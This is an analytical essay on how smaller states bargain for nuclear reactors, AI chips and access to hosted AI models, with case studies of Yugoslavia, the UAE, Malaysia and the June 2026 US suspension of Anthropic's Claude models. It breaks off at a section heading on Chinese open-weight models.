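Yugoslavia's communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, quarrelled with Stalin, and the Soviet bloc expelled the country in 1948. In 1958 the US National Security Council wrote that the split had benefited the United States because the Soviet Union lost important strategic positions and the world could see that a communist state did not have to obey Moscow. *In NATO's Backyard*, by Laković and Tasić, adds that the split strengthened NATO's southern flank.

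Western governments rewarded Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet Union with substantial aid. Early American help included 55 million dollars in Export-Import Bank credits and 69.4 million in food after a drought in 1950, according to the State Department. By 1957 the total since the break was more than 1.5 billion dollars, or over 80 dollars per Yugoslav, and most of it was military aid (TIME's *The Cold Eye*). In 1954 Yugoslavia also signed a military pact with Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, although it never joined NATO.

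### Bidding for a reactor at Vinča

Stalin's successors sought a reconciliation with Yugoslavia in 1955, so it could approach both superpowers. That April its nuclear commission discussed how to "exploit rivalry between the USSR and USA", as Miljković (2021) found in *Tito's Proliferation Puzzle*, a study based on Yugoslav archives. In September it sent the same list of requests to Washington, London and Moscow.

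Westinghouse had already written to Tito in August, offering a small power reactor that would produce 10 megawatts of electricity for about 4 million dollars. Few developing countries could have hoped for such a reactor. But the United States would keep ownership of the fuel, and the commission rejected the offer almost without discussion.

The Soviet Union let Yugoslavia own both the uranium and the heavy water. It first offered the 2-megawatt reactor it was selling to Bulgaria and others, which one Yugoslav negotiator called "the schoolboy's reactor". Yugoslavia held out for the larger model Moscow was building for China, with a heat output of 6.5 to 10 megawatts, and Moscow agreed in January 1956. The reactor would be built at Vinča, outside Belgrade.

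The terms were excellent, but the Soviet Union delivered poorly. The Yugoslavs wanted a version of the reactor that could run on natural uranium, which they hoped to produce themselves. Soviet negotiators said the redesign would take 12 to 18 months, so the Yugoslavs dropped the request and remained dependent on Soviet enriched fuel. In 1958 they asked for 85 training places and got approval for 22, mostly in subjects they cared less about. The reactor started in December 1959, almost two years later than expected, with faulty pumps, instruments and fuel channels, and it needed a general overhaul by 1963.

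Miljković argues that a small country can play one superpower against the other to its own benefit. His evidence supports this for Yugoslavia's contract with the Soviet Union, but much less for what followed. Yugoslavia was in a hurry and had turned down the Americans, so the Soviet Union created a hold-up problem simply by delivering slowly.

Yugoslavia also had help from Norway, a NATO member with an advanced nuclear laboratory at Kjeller, which trained Yugoslav scientists from 1952. Potter, Miljanic and Slaus (2000) report in *Tito's Nuclear Legacy* that Norway drafted an agreement to sell ten tons of heavy water to Yugoslavia's Vinča institute, which chose a cheaper Soviet supply instead. In 1962 a Norwegian firm delivered blueprints for a plant to separate plutonium. Yugoslavia never built the plant, but by 1966 Vinča had a laboratory version. The interest in plutonium was partly military,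 because Tito had begun a secret nuclear weapons programme after the break with Stalin.

The United States tried again in January 1960, about three weeks after the Soviet reactor opened. It promised up to $350,000 for a research reactor at Ljubljana and a laboratory for handling highly radioactive material, and waived its usual requirement for a bilateral agreement. A change of American president had already slowed cooperation when Tito said, at the Belgrade summit in September 1961, that he understood the Soviet reasons for resuming nuclear tests. The American ambassador, George Kennan, was furious, and cooperation almost stopped. It later recovered, and the Ljubljana reactor started in 1966.

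### Krško

Yugoslavia ratified the NPT in 1970. A 1969 foreign ministry paper, translated in the Wilson Center's *Yugoslavia's Ambiguous Nuclear Policy in the 1960s and 1970s*, gave two main reasons for ratifying. The treaty would help keep nuclear weapons from West Germany and Italy, and it would open the way to civilian technology.

The second hope was soon fulfilled. In June 1974 Yugoslavia signed a supply agreement with the United States and the IAEA, and in July it arranged an Export-Import Bank loan. Its electricity companies chose Westinghouse by tender, and in August they signed a contract for a complete 632-megawatt power station at Krško, in Slovenia (NEK, the plant's operator, 2024). Documents in the NRC files show that Yugoslavia promised not to use the plant for any military purpose and accepted IAEA safeguards. President Jimmy Carter's administration later tried to tighten controls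 over the used fuel, but the station began supplying electricity in October 1981 and still runs.

Tito laid the foundation stone on 1 December 1974. Later that month, military officers and scientists met at one of his country retreats to discuss which civilian projects could best hide a new weapons programme. India's test had persuaded him to revive the one he had shelved in the 1960s. Slaus, who co-wrote *Tito's Nuclear Legacy*, took part in the planning and then withdrew.

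### Why the results differed

Size did not decide who got a deal. Around 1960 India had about 440 million people, Egypt 26 million and Yugoslavia 18 million.

Washington's response to defiance depended largely on what it stood to lose. Egypt recognised Communist China in May 1956, and two months later the United States withdrew its offer to help fund the Aswan High Dam. Yugoslavia recognised communist East Germany in October 1957, and Washington announced a review of future aid but kept sending what it had already approved. Yugoslavia bordered Soviet allies, and its return to the Soviet camp would have reversed a Western gain. Egypt had never been in that camp, and Dulles seems to have thought that Nasser had no one else to turn to. India's position was closer to Yugoslavia's, because Washington wanted it as a counterweight to China.

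Domestic science had more effect after the sale. Yugoslavia spent about 35 million dollars on three nuclear institutes between 1948 and 1953, and its engineers built a small test reactor in 1958 with Soviet fuel and heavy water. At that point Egypt was only starting to send its twelve students abroad. Neither country later built its own power reactors, whereas India did after Canada left. India's size helped, since it could spread the cost of learning a design over many stations, while Yugoslavia bought just one.

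The three also faced different threats. India, with China next door, stayed outside the NPT and lost most of its foreign nuclear help. Egypt delayed ratification because of Israel and missed the period when American reactors were easiest to buy. Yugoslavia ratified early and got its power station, but once the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting sales, its officials felt that the treaty's promise of shared technology had failed and looked for ways around the rules. Yugoslavia continued its secret weapons work until July 1987 but never built a bomb.

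## The United Arab Emirates and American AI chips

In the mid-1950s Yugoslavia could get reactor offers from both superpowers. A government that wants advanced AI chips today has much less choice. It can buy from American companies if the US government agrees, or it can try to buy weaker chips, which are in short supply, from the Chinese company Huawei. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), an oil-rich federation on the Gulf, dealt with both the United States and China until 2023, when it began giving up its Chinese technology partners to buy American chips.

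### Why AI chips have so few sellers

American companies design almost all of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia sells the most, and its main rival in volume is Google. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. It prints the circuits with lithography machines, which use light to draw patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type. American export rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so a buyer that the US government refuses cannot simply order from Taiwan.

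China is the only real exception, but the United States and its allies have held it back by restricting sales of chipmaking machines. The best process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and has relied on foreign supplies that it stockpiled or smuggled in.

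Epoch AI compares output by converting every chip into H100s, an Nvidia model that first shipped in 2022:

| | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 4.5 million | 0.8 million |
| Chips, 2026 (estimate) | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Compute, 2026 (estimate, in H100s) | 23 million | 0.88 million |

Huawei therefore produces less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also estimated 4 per cent for 2026, although it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips. The gap is wider still when Google's chips are counted. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

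The comparison is less one-sided for a buyer that mainly wants to run models. That work often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's newest chip offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. A state with cheap electricity could also tolerate less efficient chips. But Huawei has too few chips to sell, and Chinese companies want them too.

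The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. At the current rate, a country's existing chips keep working, but their computing power relative to new sales falls to 40 per cent of its original level after one year and 16 per cent after two. Washington could therefore push a country out of the top rank by stopping sales, without taking back any chips.

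### What a chip licence asks for

When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses chip exports, it considers the company that will own the chips and everyone who will use them, as well as the destination country. A buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China needs a licence even if its data centre is in Malaysia or the UAE, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Users matter because, as the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a company can build a data centre anywhere and let customers connect remotely.

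In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington described a "Regulated Technology Environment", in which approved Emirati organisations follow physical and cybersecurity rules and accept regular audits and outside checks. G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the country's AI plans, built this system. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that G42 has also proposed using cryptography to track the location and use of every American chip continuously, whereas India's Cray supercomputer was monitored by guards at the door.

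The American terms also limit how many chips a local company can own. Under the framework of May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and G42 would receive 20 per cent of them directly (Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*). The rest would go to American companies running data centres in the country.

Huawei would have struggled to match even G42's fifth of the chips. On paper, a B300 does 6.75 times as much arithmetic as an Ascend 950, Huawei's newest chip, so replacing 100,000 B300s would take 675,000 Ascends, nearly half of Huawei's output for 2026. Replacing all 500,000 would take more than twice that output.

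### G42 drops its Chinese partners

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42. The company had worked with Chinese firms on AI research and used Huawei equipment. Fortune (2023) mentions TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the genomics company BGI among G42's connections.

American officials suspected that G42 was passing technology to China. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report on a 2022 US intelligence assessment. According to the assessment, G42 had given Huawei technology that helped improve Chinese air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration considered putting the company on the Entity List, which would have cut it off from most American technology.

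In 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to the UAE and several other countries. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was dropping its Chinese partners, partly because the United States led in AI. G42 removed its Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, took a seat on its board and gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology. The American and Emirati governments backed the deal with an agreement that the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the first of its kind.

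It was a good time for G42 to bargain away its supply relationship with Huawei. Washington badly wanted Huawei out of Gulf data centres, and Huawei could not have supplied chips on the scale that G42 wanted. Huawei was therefore more useful to G42 as a bargaining tool than as a source of compute.

### The tier rule and its withdrawal

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy as many AI chips as they wanted, countries of concern such as China could buy none, and everyone else could buy up to a cap. The UAE was in the middle tier despite Microsoft's deal and G42's break with China.

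President Donald Trump's administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that this let the UAE receive three or four times as many advanced chips as before. But the 2023 licence requirement stayed in place, so the UAE still had to negotiate for permission. Without common caps, a buyer's terms depended more on what it could offer, which helped the UAE because its government is wealthy.

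On 15 May Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus as the largest such project outside the United States. G42 would build it with American partners, starting with one gigawatt. A week later G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate UAE, the campus's first big project. At full size the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

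### Licences one batch at a time

In October 2025 the United States approved the first licences, for exports worth billions of dollars, but only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE had agreed to invest in America in return. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that G42 was still negotiating and insisted that it could be trusted to own the chips as well as house them.

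In November the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, the Nvidia systems built around the B300, or about a third of the 100,000 a year in the framework. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized the same number for Humain, a Saudi company founded only that May. G42 had spent two years cutting its ties with China and opening itself to American audits. Those concessions may have been necessary for the licence, but they did not get G42 more chips than Humain.

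In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains. In February Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials see whether anyone was using its chips improperly. The project may not have got far, since the State Department said after a meeting in late March that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

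The first Nvidia chips had arrived by May. Al Otaiba announced the delivery in Washington, where he also said, "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying" (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026).

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its export rules for the UAE. It removed the country from two lists of states of concern, one for missiles and one for chemical and biological weapons, and moved it to the group with the most favourable treatment, alongside India, South Korea and much of Europe.

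Many newspapers reported that the UAE could now buy AI chips without a licence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs corrected them, because the change covers only approved recipients. The text in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the chip licence for the UAE and then exempts certain buyers:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
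- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.

Other countries in the favoured group have no such list, since the Bureau does not currently enforce the chip licence requirement there unless the buyer has a parent company from China or another restricted country. An ordinary Indian company can therefore buy Nvidia's best chips more freely than an ordinary Emirati one. The Bureau expected the whole change to cut licence applications by only about 50 a year, although a single application can cover thousands of chips.

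The exemption for the American companies has no end date, but the exemptions for G42 and Core42 lapse unless the two become American companies by the deadline. The two companies can also apply to keep their approved status, an option Il Foglio omits, and the commerce secretary must decide on such requests within 30 days. Bloomberg has since reported that G42 executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment.

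The department explained the change partly by the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the chips as a reward for that help. The war probably explains the timing and the easier access to military equipment in the same rule, but it does not explain the chip access, which the two governments had agreed on in May 2025, nine months before the strikes began.

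### What was running by December 2026

| Stage | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Announced | A five-gigawatt campus, with one gigawatt first; up to 500,000 chips a year |
| Licensed | 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed for approved buyers since July 2026 |
| Delivered | A first batch of chips, announced in May 2026 without a number |
| Built | Two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts |
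| Switched on | Nothing yet at the campus, where commissioning is beginning |

In June TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* reported that the first phase should be working before the end of the year. On 8 December Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the two buildings were finished and that G42's data-centre company, Khazna, was about to start testing their power, cooling and computers before normal use. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna is also due to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

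The 200 megawatts are 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity. The company may be using some of its new chips in other data centres, since the State Department described G42's secure environment as already operational in March.

### What the Emirates sold

The UAE's largest offer was money. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and it promised to match its spending on AI infrastructure at home with equal spending in America. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 costs about $40,000, so G42's full share of 100,000 chips would cost about $4 billion a year, which is tiny next to the pledge. But the UAE will own what it buys and expects to earn a return, so the true cost of the pledge is whatever it could have earned by investing elsewhere.

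The UAE also offered American AI companies the large sites and reliable power they need, and could promise both quickly. The American operators gain much of the benefit, since they would receive four-fifths of the chips. The UAE gets rent, electricity sales and a data-centre industry, but it does not control how Oracle or Microsoft uses its own machines.

Political support mattered most after the war began. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon then went directly to the White House. Iran has threatened the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, so hosting American AI has made the UAE more of a target.

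Democrats in Congress have asked whether a private deal also helped secure the chip approvals. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm belonging to the Trump family, shortly before Trump returned to office and months before the approvals. Helberg rejected this, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips and would have sold them anyway. Nobody has shown that the purchase affected the licences.

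### Hedging, or alignment at a good price?

The UAE hedged over AI until 2023 and has not really done so since. It still trades heavily with China, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) notes, but trade in other goods would not replace American chips if Washington stopped selling them. Al Otaiba's statement that his country was not hedging was meant to please an American audience, but it was accurate.

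The UAE got a good deal in terms of quantity. In under three years, G42 went from possible blacklisting to buying Nvidia's best chips without needing a licence, and the UAE secured a campus that no Chinese company could have filled with chips. The United States has not publicly offered more to any other country that the tier rule would have capped, except perhaps Saudi Arabia.

The UAE fared much worse on control, and it has had to give up more over time. Microsoft gained a board seat and audit rights in 2024, American monitoring followed in 2026, and G42 may have to accept American owners by April 2027. TNW interprets these as concessions that each secured only temporary permission. The hold-up model fits quite well, since G42 had removed its Huawei equipment before Washington set the later conditions. But American terms also became more generous over the same period, which would not happen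 in a pure hold-up.

If G42's exemption lapses, the UAE will keep the campus. American companies can still import chips for it, and G42 can still act as their landlord and builder. But G42 would lose its right to buy new chips freely for itself, the part of the bargain that would have made the UAE an AI power in its own right. Selling a majority stake to Americans would secure the chips but put them in control of the company.

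The UAE could have kept more leverage by removing its Huawei equipment in stages, in return for written commitments on supply. I doubt Washington would have accepted this, because its suspicion of leaks to China was the main reason it was refusing to sell.

### Malaysia's Huawei announcement

Malaysia's experience suggests a buyer that depends on American chips cannot easily keep Huawei as a second supplier. On 19 May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would be the first country outside China to run Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale, with a local company, Skyvast, installing 3,000 of them by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day. The trade ministry then said that the project was private and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it.

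The US Commerce Department had warned six days before the announcement, on the day it withdrew the tier rule, that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. Malaysia had much to lose, because its fast-growing data-centre industry ran mostly on Nvidia chips. The Huawei project was tiny by comparison. Even if each Ascend had matched an H100, all 3,000 would have provided less computing power than 900 B300s.

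Yugoslavia bought a Soviet reactor and accepted an American one a few years later. Malaysia could not combine Huawei and American supply in the same way, because buying from Huawei put its American supply at risk. In the bargaining model, a buyer in this position has to subtract the value of the American chips it would lose from the value of the Chinese offer, which further weakens an already weak outside option.

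Malaysia and the UAE also differed in what they could offer Washington. In *Courting the "compute neutrals"*, Seer and Tseng describe Malaysia as a critical point in the smuggling of AI chips to China, and a Republican senator has urged the Trump administration to help it crack down on the smuggling networks. The UAE faced similar suspicions, but it could offer money and electricity, and it could replace the equipment at a single company. Malaysia disowned the Huawei project within days, before it could ask for anything in return.

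## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Claude models

Malaysia gave up a Huawei project to protect its supply of American chips, but the chips it already had would have kept working even if it had kept the project. Users of American AI models have less protection, because the models stay on the developer's servers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop serving its two newest models to foreigners. Within hours nobody could use them, and public access did not resume until 1 July.

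### Access for more than fifteen countries

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding flaws in software. This helps people exploit flaws as well as fix them, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme. Within weeks they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

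On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including operators of power, water, health and communications systems. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was also about to join. Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion but chose the partners itself.

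On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government said it feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

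Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. So the company switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected, which should have included the older Mythos Preview. But *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, reports that the EU lost the Mythos access it had gained days before. Some of the foreign partners who joined on 2 June may have lost access too.

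The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department had issued such letters before, but never one covering all foreigners worldwide. The letters are also quick to issue. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but a letter does not need their formal approval, according to remarks by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export bureau, reported by S&P Global.

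Export law may not cover a hosted model. When someone in Paris sends Claude a question and receives an answer, the model itself does not move. Whether the developer has exported anything is unsettled, according to Harvard Law Review. Anthropic complied without waiting for the legal question to be resolved, as almost any company would have with 90 minutes' notice.

The White House then asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved, as Axios reported on 25 June in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he did not want this to become the norm. The limited release began on 26 June. On the same day, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American users, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model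 Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

| 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
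| From 1 July | Anyone | The American group, while Anthropic negotiated access for foreign partners |

### Why a hosted model can disappear in an evening

When someone uses a hosted model, their question goes over the internet to a data centre, where chips compute a reply that is sent back. The customer never has a copy of the model, so the developer can withdraw it from every customer at once by no longer accepting requests.

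Customers who bought access to Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services lost it too. The suspension also affects people who use Claude only through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to search their coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents for connections to the two models. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could depend on Fable 5 without having chosen it.

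A buyer with a working reactor or data centre can look for another supplier before it feels the full loss of the old one. India had more than four years between the American law of 1978 and the French fuel agreement for Tarapur, and the station kept running while India bargained. Chips also keep working after sales stop. A customer of a hosted model has to start looking for a replacement after the service has gone.

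A customer that loses access to a model keeps the work already done with it. A water company that used Mythos to find and repair flaws still has the repaired software. It could also use Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, so it lost only the newest model's advantage over the next best. That loss was probably small for most Fable 5 users, who had had the model for three days and had built little around it. In the terms of the bargaining model, switching was still easy. The same order would do much more harm if it covered a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

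The request to OpenAI matters for the same reason. Anthropic and OpenAI compete hard for customers, but both answer to the US government, which restricted the newest model from each company within two weeks. Using both suppliers therefore gives a foreign buyer little protection against being cut off.

### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick lifted the controls on three conditions, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists from his letter. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

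Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the company's own, more detailed list:

- Government testers get early access to models that matter for national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- Anthropic tells the government quickly about serious ways round the safeguards, and shares its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- Anthropic sets up teams for joint security research and gives the government computing capacity for it.
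- Anthropic works with the government and other developers towards a common, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic had already been working with American officials on testing for nearly two years. It also added a filter that blocks the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also causes more refusals of harmless requests.

All four commitments concern the American government, and no other government received a promise of notice, consultation or continued supply. Anthropic said it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination, but a foreign ministry cannot base its plans on that hope.

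### How other governments answered

The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of such AI models, but called its reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He warned that American AI firms could lose value if their government could switch off access like a light. The bargaining model predicts the same loss. Macron also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

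Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, saw the order as evidence that relying on a few powerful American firms is risky, according to Semafor. The European Commission said measures against dangerous models should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

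European politicians drew different lessons from the suspension. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, treated access to the best models as a question of military strength. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed Britain's own policy, which he said put safety ahead of building AI capacity. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Nolan (2026) collected these reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

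Most of the proposals would take years to carry out. On 3 June the Commission had presented a plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but it had not settled who would pay. Nolan reports that Mistral, the strongest European developer, was trying to raise money at a valuation of about 23 billion dollars. Anthropic's last funding round had valued it at 965 billion. Europe could build an outside option, but in June 2026 it had none that matched the models it had lost.

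India has no military alliance with the United States, though it had joined Pax Silica in February. As a guest at Evian, Prime Minister Narendra Modi also warned of a sudden cut-off, and a debate about dependence followed in India.

### Whether alliance helped

Alliance gave no protection against the order itself. France, Japan, India and the UAE lost the models at the same moment, although the UAE's ambassador had recently announced in Washington that his country was not hedging. British users also lost Fable 5, although Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had worked with Anthropic to check the model's safeguards before the launch.

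Allies had easier access to the people who could change the decision. On the first evening at Evian, G7 representatives asked Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the strongest American models. Rose, Rinke and Payne report in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* that the partners could be countries or companies. The talks produced no agreement, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. Fortune (2026) reports that eleven days later Lutnick used the same phrase in the letter that partly restored Mythos 5. Chatham House notes that everyone on the first list of partners was American.

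Allied pressure does not appear to have brought the models back. Lutnick tied the reversal to Anthropic's promises, and Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It was losing business and preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign customers benefited because the company wanted to sell to them. That would help them much less if a developer kept its best model at home, or if the government cared more about security than about the developer's sales.

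### One-off or precedent

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagrees with the many European politicians who described the order as a "kill switch" that Washington had used against them. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) concludes that the order separated Americans from foreigners because of the law, not because officials chose to punish allies. He cites press reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. Anthropic did not, and export control was the strongest legal tool officials could use immediately. American export law restricts what foreigners receive and gives officials no obvious way to stop Americans using an American product at home. In the 1990s, for example, the United States limited exports of strong encryption but not its domestic use.

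The administration was also already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic contested the security case for the order, saying that older models, including a competitor's, could do what had alarmed the government. Kessler said the department had made its own evaluation of the risks. If the order was a disputed judgement about one model from a company out of favour with the administration, other countries need not expect many more like it.

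Christakis is persuasive about 12 June, but his reading fits later events less well. By 26 June officials could choose who got Mythos 5 back, and they began with Americans only. The quarrel with Anthropic cannot explain the request to OpenAI either. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos, and that it now did so for "models of that caliber".

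Others saw the order as a precedent. On 15 June the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a step towards the "practical normalisation of access cut-offs to foreign services". In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, published in October, Winter-Levy (2026) sees the two June restrictions as the beginnings of a system in which Washington limits who may use the strongest models.

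Later events support part of this. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearing house for information on software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the government would now have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies take part voluntarily. After the June suspension, however, companies have good reason to treat a government request as more than a suggestion.

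In August, officials met technology companies to finish a procedure for reviewing models before release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the procedure covers only closed models, which users cannot download, and that it was unclear whether the White House would publish the details.

If officials approve partners before a release, they have less need to withdraw access suddenly. A foreign hospital is then less likely to lose a model it relies on, but it may never get the model. The new procedure therefore reduces the hold-up problem by giving some foreign buyers a worse offer from the start. The order of 12 June may well not be repeated in the same form, but the government still has a role in choosing who gets the strongest models.

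Britain's experience in the autumn suggests that an ally can still win exceptions. The administration had asked American developers not to show new models to the AI Security Institute before release. In October it dropped that request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain has one of the few government bodies able to test such models well, which makes it useful to the developers and perhaps to Washington. But the exception covers only testers, not British companies or hospitals, and the administration can withdraw it.

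By early December 2026 the Commerce Department had apparently issued no general rule on which foreigners may use American models. Its newest rule, in force since 19 November, requires a data centre to get a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials wanted to stop such companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot import, according to BIS (2026), the department's export bureau.

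The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Malaysia's own companies therefore need Washington's permission to buy more of these chips, even though their government disowned the Huawei project.

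## Chinese open-weight models as an alternative supply

Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 because none of them had a copy of it. An open-weight model avoids that problem because users run their own copy of its trained parameters, or weights. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key releases since 2023, and the first four for 2026 are all Chinese. A middle power that loses an American model could switch to a Chinese one if it has the chips to run it.

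### What a download gives a buyer
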